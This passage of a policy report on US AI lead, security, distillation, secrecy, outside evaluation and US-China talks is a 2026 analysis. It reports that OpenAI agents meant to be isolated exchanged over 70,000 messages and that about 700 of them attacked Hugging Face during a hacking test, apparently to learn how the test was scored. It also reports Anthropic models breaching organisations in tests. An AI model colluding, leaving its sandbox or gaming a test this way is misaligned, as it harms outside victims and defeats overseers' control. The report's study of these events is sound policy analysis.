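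Followers can also deliberately switch to other channels. If a distiller that loses access replaces half of what it lost this way, a measure that would have halved the spillover cuts it by only a quarter, and the gain after a year falls from 3.3 months to 1.5. Followers can also switch methods within distillation. American companies now hide their models' reasoning, but ChinaTalk notes that the tools a coding model uses mostly run on the customer's own machine. A rival can still record which files the model opened, what it changed and which tests it ran, and train on that sequence. According to the same article, this kind of programming is the skill for which Chinese companies have drawn most on American models.

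In her Senate testimony, Toner warned against assuming that Chinese advances come only from theft. She said some measures against distillation could backfire by making American companies less competitive or diverting resources from other threats. She preferred measures that also help against hackers and insiders, such as sharing intelligence about attackers.

When the channels really are independent, the effect is the opposite, and closing the last one adds the most time. If two channels each carry half of the spillover, closing one adds 3.3 months in the first year and closing the other adds another 5.1. A partial programme can therefore fall short even where a complete one would succeed.

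### The lead belongs to the country

All these months are added to the lead over China. The same measures do much less for a company's lead over its American competitors, whose own speed in the model is close to the leader's. Against a rival that moves at 0.95 of the leader's speed, perfect secrecy adds 0.6 of a month in a year, but a leader that slows its research by a tenth to achieve it loses 1.2 months.

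The company still pays the full cost of its own defences. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic might give up 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue to keep distillers out. If the measures work, every American developer shares in the longer lead over China. But if distillers move to OpenAI's models, as some apparently did in 2026, Anthropic loses the revenue without lengthening the lead.

For this reason IFP wants the government to raise the minimum standard of protection across the industry. It recommends that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation draw up common guidelines with the companies. A bill now before Congress would shield companies from antitrust suits when they warn each other about distillers. IFP would amend it to require courts to dismiss such suits promptly. A company that faced a long disclosure process before dismissal might choose not to warn others.

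## The cost to open science and outside scrutiny

A company that hides its work from rivals usually hides it from scientists, regulators and the public too. It can withhold its methods, its model weights, or facts about risk, such as safety test results and accident reports. Keeping some of these secret protects a lead more than keeping others secret.

### What a lead requires hiding

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of California's governor to advise on regulating AI, argues that a company loses little or none of its advantage by publishing what its competitors already know. The company can give sensitive commercial information to the government instead, provided the government keeps it secure. The table applies this rule to methods, weights and facts about risk.

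| What a company hides | Does hiding it protect a lead? | Who else loses |
|---|---|---|
| Methods that rivals lack | Yes, until rivals find or learn them | Researchers who could check the methods and build on them |
| Methods that rivals already use | No | The same researchers |
| Weights of its best model | Yes | Researchers who need to look inside a model |
| Weights of a model that rivals have matched | Hardly | The same researchers |
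| Test results, safety practices, accidents | Seldom | Regulators, customers and the public |

The rule is hard to apply because a company rarely knows what its rivals know, so a cautious one will keep too much secret. IFP thinks most leading companies in the United States and China already understand the general technical measures of how AI improves, so publishing them is unlikely to change who is ahead. IFP makes an exception for recent breakthroughs that foreign companies lack.

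Disclosing a model's risks can also help attackers and rivals. Attackers can use a detailed account of an unrepaired flaw, which is why Bommasani and colleagues want developers to warn those who can fix a flaw before publishing it. Test results can show competitors that an approach works, as o1's scores did in 2024. This matters most for unreleased models, because rivals can test released ones themselves.

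Companies have other reasons to hide bad news. Bommasani and colleagues note that ExxonMobil's researchers predicted global warming with 63 to 83 per cent accuracy while the company publicly called such projections uncertain. Hiding its findings protected the company more from regulation than from competitors.

### What the companies have stopped publishing

Leading developers have become less open about their best models. According to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, number of parameters, dataset size or training time for several of their largest systems. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers out of 100 on what they make public. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA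 despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026).

Part of the latest fall comes from new criteria and from new entrants such as xAI, which scored 14, so the ranking of the six companies scored every year is a better guide. Stanford University (2025) reports that Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025, and OpenAI from second to second-to-last. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, its flagship model.

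The evidence of a decline in industry research papers is weaker. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that the share of papers at top AI conferences with industry funding fell from 11 per cent in 2020 to 9 per cent in 2022. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) found that the share of papers with an industry author at five conferences, studied from 2014 to 2024, had dropped notably since a peak between 2018 and 2021. These shares could also have fallen because academics published more. Both declines began before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, so the present race cannot have started them. Industry papers also document their work more fully than before.

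A preprint by John Ioannidis of Stanford and colleagues counted papers from 317 private AI companies worth over $1 billion. Herald Business' *Over half of AI unicorns have published zero research papers* reports that 52 per cent of them had never led a paper. Together, the 317 companies led 950 of the 919,486 AI papers published in 2025. Only eight researchers at OpenAI, which employs about 4,500 people, had written five or more papers. The study excludes Google and Meta because they are publicly traded, and it does not show how publishing has changed over time. *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026) points out that it also leaves out blog posts and technical reports, where many AI companies now announce their work.

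Companies would probably publish less even without fear of foreign rivals. In 许's article, the AI researcher Nur Ahmed says a drug company can patent a discovery and publish it, whereas an AI company often gains little from publishing. Google patented parts of the transformer design that it published in 2017, and another researcher says nobody pays Google for it. No study separates the effect of this commercial motive from that of security, so it is unknown how much more science would lose under stricter secrecy.

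Companies still publish safety research, but only on some subjects. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared five leading AI companies with six universities, using 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. The companies concentrated increasingly on work done before release, such as alignment and testing. Outsiders are badly placed to study models after release. In the 2024 transparency index, developers averaged 15 per cent for disclosing the effects of their models in use, the lowest score for any area.

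### What safety research needs from open weights

Some safety research cannot work from a model's answers alone. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), outsiders who have the weights can study how a model's internal calculations produce its behaviour (interpretability research), check a developer's safety claims, and rehearse attacks with the same tools a real attacker would use. Some alignment research needs the weights too. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.ai, which releases open-weight models and so has an interest in the case for them.

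Releasing a model's weights does not make it fully open. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can repeat a model's training without its data and training code, which most open-weight developers keep private. DeepSeek and Meta have both released weights but score poorly on the transparency index.

A longer lead would make outside safety research less current. Independent researchers already work on open-weight models about four to seven months behind the frontier. If security and secrecy added another seven months, they would be about a year behind. They could not find a problem that first appeared in the newest models until an open model had it too.

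Releasing the best models' weights would remove this delay, but nobody can recall weights after release, and users can remove the safeguards. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes that developers open a model only as far as its demonstrated safety allows. Under the California rule, a company could also release a model once rivals had matched it, with almost no effect on its lead. Such a model could still help criminals, so the company would have to judge that danger separately.

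### The break-in at Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how the public can learn about a risk from the victim before the company responsible knows of its own part. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) and Fortune's coverage of it, OpenAI's agents attacked from 11 to 13 July during a test of their hacking ability, Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

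OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack. In the meantime, it had paused some of its training. On the same day as the report, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, published an investigation with Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. METR's *Featured Research* says that METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free access to their models.

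The investigators could add a lot because OpenAI let them read the agents' records. They reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. Hugging Face had logs of what the attackers did on its own systems, but not of the messages the agents exchanged. Companies now closely guard models' reasoning against distillers, but investigators need that reasoning to explain why a model did something.

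Even with OpenAI's cooperation, the investigators got access slowly. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, which carries a Reuters report, says that they planned to spend two days at OpenAI but ended up spending six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. Under the original plan, they would have had to write their report from incomplete records.

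OpenAI also redacted information that was not public. METR and Redwood changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone after hearing from the company, but said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. They admitted that their drafting and redaction decisions were influenced by a worry about deterring companies from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents.

An incident might take longer to come out, or never come out, if there is no outside victim to report it. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations in badly configured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). The public learned of some of this about three months late. A rival would have gained little from hearing sooner that such a test had gone wrong.

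### The argument against building in secret

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, made a broader case against secrecy in April 2025. In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he sees a good chance that someone will train AGI by the end of the decade and expects its developer to keep it secret by default.

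He argues that secrecy would make people more likely to lose control of the system. Only those who know it exists can look for signs of trouble or criticise the plan for controlling it. Secrecy would also concentrate power, since the same few people could decide how to use the system before anyone else could object.

A company might answer that announcing such a system would make its rivals work harder. Kokotajlo used to think so, but he came to expect that rivals would race about as hard as they could anyway. He also expected the Chinese government to find out about the system even if the American public did not. He points out that the Manhattan Project kept its secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

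The Soviet example supports only part of Kokotajlo's answer, because Stalin did not commit the resources until the public news of Hiroshima led him to. Chinese companies may already be doing all their chips allow, but their government has not merged them into one national effort, and an announcement of AGI might persuade it to. Kokotajlo's answer also applies less well to American competitors, because they probably have no spies in one another's labs and could learn something from the announcement.

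His argument is strongest for facts about risk. A developer could announce that it had such a system, and publish test results and its plan for controlling it, without revealing the training recipe. Rivals would still learn from the announcement that the goal was within reach.

### Letting some outsiders in

Companies can answer Kokotajlo's objections in part by showing an outsider what they hide from everyone else. For example, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) says that Anthropic gave METR a draft of an internal review and answered more than two dozen questions. METR also notes that Anthropic's report relies substantially on evidence that is not public. Readers cannot check that evidence, so they have to trust METR's judgement of it.

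An evaluator embedded in a company can look for evidence instead of relying on what the company chooses to provide. In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei pledged to let in such evaluators and said they should publish their main findings "without editorial control". OpenAI made a similar pledge days later. But the Indian Express reports that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A contract that Reuters saw can stop a testing firm from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

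Anthropic announced a more generous arrangement on 15 October. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees now have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk staff. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks and incidents. They still cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of Anthropic's models. The company is developing three tiers of access.

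| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic may redact and the evaluator may object publicly | None named |
| 3 | Similar to an employee's | Similar to tier 2 | METR |

The terms AI companies set for outside evaluators have improved. METR once had to submit certain reports to companies for approval. Companies could not block publication of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), but they could leave the project without anyone being told, and METR did not note every redaction. OpenAI says that it does not want to approve whole reports and that evaluators may disclose major redactions. It also plans to let outside groups test models during training, according to *AI labs sought control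 over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026).

The companies still choose their evaluators and can end their access. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation group Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". The voluntary accord that President Trump and AI executives signed in September includes independent evaluation as one of its four measures but does not specify how it should work.

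#### Whistleblowers and disclosure laws

Whistleblower laws can help bring out facts that a company would prefer to keep from any evaluator, but Bommasani and colleagues note that many of these laws protect only people who report illegal acts. A company that released a model in breach of its own safety policy might not have broken any law. California's SB 53 goes further and, according to IFP, can protect employees who reasonably believe that their company's work creates a catastrophic danger.

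California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks that cover the models they use internally. When the California report appeared in June 2025, Illinois was considering similar legislation that included annual outside audits. By IFP's reading, neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to disclose the July incident.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress that month, would require companies to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. If the 72 hours had started when OpenAI identified its agents, the company would have had to report by about 23 July. Developers would also send the Department of Commerce confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of AI. Officials would then learn facts that a company wanted to keep from rivals, much as the California report suggests.

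### Where need-to-know rules get in the way

Strict need-to-know rules make all of these checks harder. Under RAND's stricter levels for protecting methods, a researcher sees only a summary of other teams' work. She may know too little to form a reasonable belief that the whole project is dangerous, and without that belief the law may not protect her if she speaks out. Monitoring software meant to catch spies could just as easily flag an employee collecting evidence of a danger outside her own job.

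Unlike compartmentalised staff, evaluators need to see the work of many teams to judge a company's risks. The companies have discussed having their own employees watch embedded evaluators at work, while METR wants to interview staff in private. The companies have also discussed barring evaluators from working at two companies at once, which would limit leaks to competitors but make it harder for one team to compare how different companies handle the same risk.

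Outside evaluators would add little risk of espionage by comparison. At the highest rate of spying in Dean's forecast, adding six evaluators to 100 people with access would raise the chance that the group includes a spy from 63 to about 66 per cent. The evaluators would also have to follow the same security rules as everyone else.

IFP recommends both more public disclosure and more "information siloing" against spies. Companies can do both if they silo training recipes and leave test results, incident records and safety practices open. But the Indian Express cites a person familiar with past dealings who says that information companies consider crucial intellectual property can also bear on a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions. If a new training method made a model deceptive, an evaluator without access to the method could describe the deception but might not be able to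 explain its cause.

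## The cost to cooperation with rivals

AI companies hesitate to show their work even to evaluators they have chosen. If the United States and China agreed to slow AI development, each would have to show some of its work to its main rival. Supporters of a longer American lead think it would make such an agreement more likely, but critics think the effort to secure the lead would make one less likely.

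### Leverage or provocation

In its May paper, Anthropic argued that AI safety talks with China are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead. In its favourable scenario for 2028, the lead gives Washington leverage to win Beijing's cooperation on AI governance and trade. In a close race, Anthropic expects companies on both sides to release models sooner and test them less, and governments to put off regulation for fear of falling behind. IFP also expects a longer lead to bring leverage in negotiations. On the day Anthropic published its paper, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries could discuss AI "because we are in the lead", according to Avcioglu's *US can hold AI talks with China* (2026).

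None of them explains how a lead produces a concession. A lead might do so by changing what the follower expects. A freeze on development keeps both sides where they are, so it suits a follower that expects to fall further behind and hurts one that expects to catch up. Security that widens the gap could therefore make China readier to sign a freeze, but it would also give the United States less reason to offer one. The two governments would need some other motive, such as a danger they both fear. IFP expects dangerous capabilities to spread as training becomes more efficient, so Chinese companies may eventually face the same risks as American ones.

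Aschenbrenner's critics draw on a 2023 University of Toronto doctoral thesis by the political scientist Nathan Sears, who studied ten dangers to humanity, including nuclear weapons, the ozone hole and climate change. Sears found that the great powers usually failed to act together when their leaders treated the danger as a matter of national survival. The critics say Aschenbrenner invites the same failure by presenting China, more than AI itself, as the threat. Governments that believe they must be first will race even when no competitor is close. In the late 1950s, for example, many Americans feared a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, but satellite photographs in 1961 showed that the Soviets had far fewer long-range missiles than feared.

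Sears's cases don't all support the critics. He counts nuclear proliferation and biological weapons as partial successes, and governments negotiated both treaties during the Cold War, when each superpower saw the other as a threat to its survival. Rivalry may also lead governments both to talk about survival and to fail to agree. The 1972 biological weapons treaty had a different weakness. It provided for no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its weapons programme after signing it.

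The history of nuclear agreements does not show that a larger lead makes agreement with a rival easier. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons in 1946 and could not get the Soviet Union to accept the Baruch Plan. It was well ahead in long-range missiles when the two countries signed a partial test ban in 1963, and roughly level when they limited those missiles in 1972.

Secrecy can also make a country lose the cooperation of its allies, as when the Atomic Energy Act shut out Britain or when allies lost access to Claude Mythos in 2026.

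### What the two governments agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. American measures against Chinese AI companies coincided with two of the meetings.

| Date (2026) | American measure | Result of the talks |
|---|---|---|
| May, Beijing | None at the summit | Plan for talks on best practices |
| September, Washington | NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six Chinese companies of distillation | Direct channel for reporting serious AI incidents; regular dialogue |
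| November, Shenzhen | New rule on chips in overseas data centres | Understanding on military AI; promise of "joint guardrails" |

In May, Bessent said the talks would produce a protocol to keep non-state groups from getting hold of powerful models. Officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive. Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) called them the two countries' first AI dialogue and noted that Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails at the time. Later that month, the two presidents agreed on the incident channel and on what the White House called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

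The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November produced the most specific commitment. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the presidents agreed that AI should not be allowed to take major military action by itself. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this commitment. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The two governments have yet to decide which operations count as major.

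Trump also announced the "joint guardrails", a change from his earlier position. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what they would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them. In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

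None of these agreements limits how fast either country develops AI, so they are weak evidence for the leverage claim. China had little reason to refuse what it promised. Xi had already agreed with President Biden in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The American lead also stayed at roughly six to eight months throughout 2026, so there is no larger or smaller lead to compare it with.

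A lead gives leverage only if its holder is willing to trade some of it away, and the American government showed little sign of that. Bessent said after Shenzhen that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. He added that the military understanding had nothing to do with competition.

The critics' case holds up somewhat better, though the talks survived more friction than critics might have predicted. The September accusations did not prevent that month's agreements, and Trump met Xi on the day the chip rule took effect. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that chips came up neither in Trump's opening remarks nor in China's account of the meeting. But China's Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures over the rule that week, and analysts told CNA that Beijing was ready to respond to further restrictions with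 its own.

That threat concerned export controls, not companies' efforts to protect their weights or hide their models' reasoning. A government has more grounds to object when another country cuts off its supplies than when a foreign company protects its own files, so ordinary security seems to do little diplomatic harm. Public accusations of theft are more provocative, and a secret government project like the one Aschenbrenner proposed would probably be even more so.

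Some signs suggest that the American lead makes China race harder. Anthropic quotes a Chinese security analyst who reacted to Mythos Preview by saying that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had a Gatling gun. Anthropic cites the remark as evidence of the model's importance, but a government that believed the analyst would have a strong reason to catch up. Bessent said that Chinese companies were ordering few of the American chips they could still buy because they were building up their own supply. That effort began long before 2026, so the latest security measures cannot have caused it.

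### Watching a rival without learning its secrets

An agreement to slow down gives each side a reason to cheat, since whoever keeps going while the other stops gains ground. Each side would need to know where the other's AI chips are and what they are doing. IFP describes four ways to check the second without exposing a company's methods or weights:

- **Power meters.** Training a model makes thousands of chips work in step, which produces large, coordinated peaks in electricity use. Running a finished model usually draws less power and draws it more evenly. A meter could tell the two apart without anyone reading the data, but an operator might disguise one as the other.
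- **Reports from the chips.** Modern AI chips can already certify some facts about the code they are running, using the confidential computing that also protects weights from thieves. Chipmakers would have to make these reports much harder to fake.
- **Spot checks.** An automatic system reruns a small sample of a data centre's jobs and confirms that they match what the operator declared. Inspectors never see the data.
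- **AI inspectors.** A model that both sides trust examines the secret material, reports only whether the operator broke the agreement, and then has its memory wiped. The operator could try to trick the model with carefully written text.

Spot checks work like tax audits. Suppose the system reruns a random 1 per cent of jobs, and a cheat has hidden 100 forbidden jobs among legitimate ones. The chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. With 300 forbidden jobs, it is 95 per cent. Small samples can therefore expose a large training run but will often miss a short one.

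None of the four methods is ready. IFP estimates that barely 50 people worldwide work on the problem, even by optimistic counts. It wants the US government and AI companies to build a test data centre and run contests in which teams try to cheat on mock agreements. Until the technology improves, governments that wanted a reliable agreement would probably have to carry out large-scale inspections or shut down data centres. American involvement in the research could make other governments trust the results less.

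#### What the methods cannot show

Checks on chips reveal little about progress in algorithms, which is easier to hide. If both sides obeyed an agreement to freeze training compute, better methods could still triple effective compute each year, at the rate RAND gives. That is about two-fifths of the previous growth rate on a logarithmic scale. The freeze might also slow the search for better methods, since experiments need chips, but neither side could see how fast the other's methods were improving.

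The purpose of the work is even harder to check. IFP defines pacing partly as moving compute from risky AI research to safety research, but concedes that a rule allowing reinforcement learning only to make models safer may be impossible in principle to verify. Governments could more easily verify a limit on total training, but that would be blunter than the pacing IFP recommends.

Meters also don't help with undeclared data centres. IFP proposes that intelligence agencies look for these using satellite images, infrared sensors, spies and records of chip sales. Export controls could make this harder by pushing China to use its own chips. American officials can trace American chips through their makers and may one day build checks into them, but they would have less control over Chinese-made chips inside China.

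#### Security against inspection

Verification can also weaken security, because any inspection device could give spies a way in. IFP therefore recommends keeping its fully verifiable data centre separate from a data centre built to SL5, RAND's highest level of protection.

The risk of a leak is greater for training methods than for model weights. A compromised meter that secretly sent out one bit a minute would need about 30 million years to leak a two-terabyte model, but only about six days to leak a kilobyte of text about a training method. Inspectors would have to control both what a device measures and how it reports.

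IFP cites Project Vela as a Cold War precedent. The Pentagon's research agency ran it to detect nuclear explosions and check Soviet compliance with the 1963 test ban. The first Vela satellites launched in October 1963, the month the treaty took effect. The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect explosions from outside the other's territory. It left out underground tests because small ones were hard to tell from earthquakes and the two governments could not agree on how many inspections to allow.

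Under the 1972 missile agreements, the United States and the Soviet Union counted each other's launchers by satellite and promised not to conceal them deliberately, but neither had to reveal how its missiles worked. An AI agreement could similarly let companies keep their weights and methods secret while requiring them to leave their data centres open to view. The comparison has limits, since a satellite can count missile silos but cannot see what a data centre is computing.

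### The threat of sabotage

A rival that cannot see what a project is doing may decide to attack it. This argument appears in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They reason that the first state to build superintelligence might dominate all the others, or lose control of it and endanger everyone, so other states would act before either could happen. Those states could start with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, then attack power plants or cooling systems, and finally bomb data centres.

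Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear age's mutual assured destruction. They think it could keep the peace, because a state that expects sabotage has little to gain from a bid for dominance. They therefore oppose a Manhattan Project for superintelligence, which would take years and be too large to hide. They also think states could use the threat of attack to demand inspections, so that nobody bombs a data centre that only serves ordinary customers.

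Some of Aschenbrenner's critics made a related point in 2024. He expected superintelligence to overcome even a nuclear deterrent. They answered that, if so, a nuclear power that saw it coming would have a strong reason to strike first. They also saw some hope in this, because governments that realised they could not safely win a race to superintelligence might agree not to race.

There are several objections to MAIM:

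- Nobody can say what should trigger an attack. A missile launch is unmistakable, but AI progress is gradual, and a government might act too late or attack a harmless project.
- An attack might only cause a delay. The developer would still have its methods and probably copies of its weights, and it could spread its work over more sites.
- Bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start a war, so the threat may not be believable. A covert cyberattack is more believable but does less damage.
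- An attack can drive a programme into hiding. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq began a larger and better concealed effort to build a bomb.

Supporters of MAIM can reply that nuclear deterrence also worked without clear limits, and that the leading state may hold back even if sabotage is only fairly likely. The weakest part of their case is the assumption that each state knows roughly how advanced the other's AI is. In July 2026 OpenAI took a week to discover that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, and a foreign intelligence service would usually know less than the company.

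If the threat of sabotage is real, a long lead is most dangerous when rivals cannot tell what the leader is building. Publishing test results and control plans would reduce that danger, but it would not reassure a rival that feared the model itself. Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, seems to share some of that fear. According to VOA, he wrote in November 2026 that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter than they are.

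### Why a slowdown needs security

Verification would do little good if either side could steal the other's models. Suppose the United States and China both stopped training for six months while the United States was eight months ahead. A Chinese agency that stole the best American model would close that gap at once. Power meters would not detect the theft, because running a stolen model looks like running any other finished model. The United States could not move ahead again without breaking the agreement. Securing model weights would therefore remove one of the largest rewards for cheating, and a leader that trusted its security would take less risk by signing.

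An agreement would also have to cover models that developers give away. Bessent's stated aim in May was to keep powerful models from non-state groups, but most Chinese companies publish their models' weights, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. China would have to persuade its companies to withhold their most dangerous models, which would somewhat weaken their strategy of competing through wide adoption. American companies already withhold theirs, so China would make most of the concessions on this point.

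Both governments would also have to separate monitoring from theft. IFP wants American agencies to spy on Chinese AI companies' executives, research leaders and computer systems, partly to check whether China is keeping its commitments. The same access could be used to steal weights and methods, and China has no way to tell which the Americans intend. The 1972 agreements dealt with a simpler version of this problem by protecting satellites, which could count launchers but could not steal missiles.

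## Whether a protected lead is spent on safety

A longer lead gives a developer more time to make its own systems safe only if the developer spends some of the lead. It can slow down or move people and compute from building more capable models to safety work, and either choice lets the follower come closer. A leader that does neither reaches dangerous capabilities on the same date as before, so it gains no time for its own safety work. Its rival is further behind by then, so defenders have longer to prepare for the rival's systems. That has some value if the rival is the more careless of the two. Anthropic noted in May that only three of 13 leading Chinese companies had published any safety test results by 2025.

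Moving a large share of compute to safety work may shorten a lead less than one might expect because, as ChinaTalk points out, each step up in capability takes multiplicatively more compute. IFP's figures imply about 3.25 months of lead for each doubling of the compute advantage. At that rate, American developers who moved a quarter of their compute to safety work would lose about six weeks of their lead over China, and those who moved half would lose a little over three months. A company that moved a quarter on its own would also lose about six weeks against its American competitors, and many leads among them last no longer than that.

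Not every use of the freed compute would make AI safer. IFP defines pacing as moving resources out of the riskiest automated research and into either safety research or the wider use of AI. A company could therefore meet this definition by using the compute to serve more customers with its existing models.

### Restraint that depends on a lead

Xataka's *El CEO de Anthropic avisa* reports that in early 2025 Dario Amodei wanted the United States to use export controls to hold a two-year lead over China, and to use part of that lead to put safeguards in place. He argued that if the two countries were level at every stage, nothing would stop either from pushing ahead.

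A year later, Anthropic added a similar condition to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company must have as its models become more dangerous. The policy used to include a pledge to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate. Under version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (February 2026).

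Pausing only with a significant lead makes sense if a competitor would otherwise soon build the same thing with weaker safeguards. But this condition also makes a pause least likely in a close race, when companies have the most reason to cut corners. Leads among American developers often last only weeks, so Anthropic would seldom be sure that it had a significant lead.

In June Anthropic made another conditional offer, to slow down if every rival did the same. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from Tech Trenches, calls this a pledge Anthropic would never have to keep, because at least one rival would always refuse.

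Anthropic did give up part of a lead that spring. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as writing in October that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". This fits the February policy, since Anthropic was far enough ahead to wait. However, Anthropic continued its research while it delayed the release, and by June it had Mythos 5, which was far better than Mythos Preview at writing attacks.

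### An extra year or two

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) called for the whole industry to slow down. Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models then could not act coherently on their own or deceive anyone in a significant way. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He wrote that current models are worth studying, and he believed that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if companies used the time to work on alignment.

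Amodei's plan has three steps. Companies would first admit outside evaluators, as Anthropic has since done. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and finally governments would seek an agreement with China. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, the second step may need limited exemptions from antitrust law. He also prefers checkpoints to an open-ended pause. Once a model reached a set level of capability, its developer would need evidence of particular safety properties before developing it further or releasing it.

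The Anthropic co-founder would not accept a slowdown that let China overtake the United States and its allies. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he backed limits on chips and chipmaking equipment, stronger protection against model theft, and measures against distillation. His proposal therefore combines restraint in AI development with security.

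The spillover model used earlier gives a rough idea of whether the present lead is long enough to allow Amodei's extra year or two. He feared that a swarm of misaligned agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Suppose the critical level is 12 months away at the present pace. Gaining one extra year would mean covering that distance at half speed, over 24 months, and gaining two would mean covering it at a third of the speed, over 36 months. The table starts from a lead of eight months and shows how much of it would remain at the end, in months of progress at the 2026 pace. The follower's own speed is the fraction of the leader's present pace at which it could progress without learning from the leader.

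| Extra time | Follower's own speed | Lead left, spillover unchanged | Lead left, spillover halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.3 | 2.9 | 5.7 |
| One year | 0.7 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Two years | 0.3 | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| Two years | 0.7 | Overtaken | Overtaken |

If China depends heavily on American progress, the United States could take the extra year and still be ahead, and better security would leave it with a larger lead. If China can do most of the work alone, better security would be just enough for the United States to take one extra year and stay ahead, but not two.

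Lifland (2026) doubts that two years would be enough. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, he writes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead is nowhere near that long. He does not think people are a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI's help. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate with China. He would rely on a protected lead only if that failed, with American companies resuming as slowly as they could without losing while the United States also tried to slow China down.

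### The pauses of 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both held work back in 2026. The table draws on OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026), Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, and Amodei's account of Mythos.

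| Company | What it held back | When | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | General release of Mythos | February to June | About four months |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Announced 18 August | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | At least ten days |
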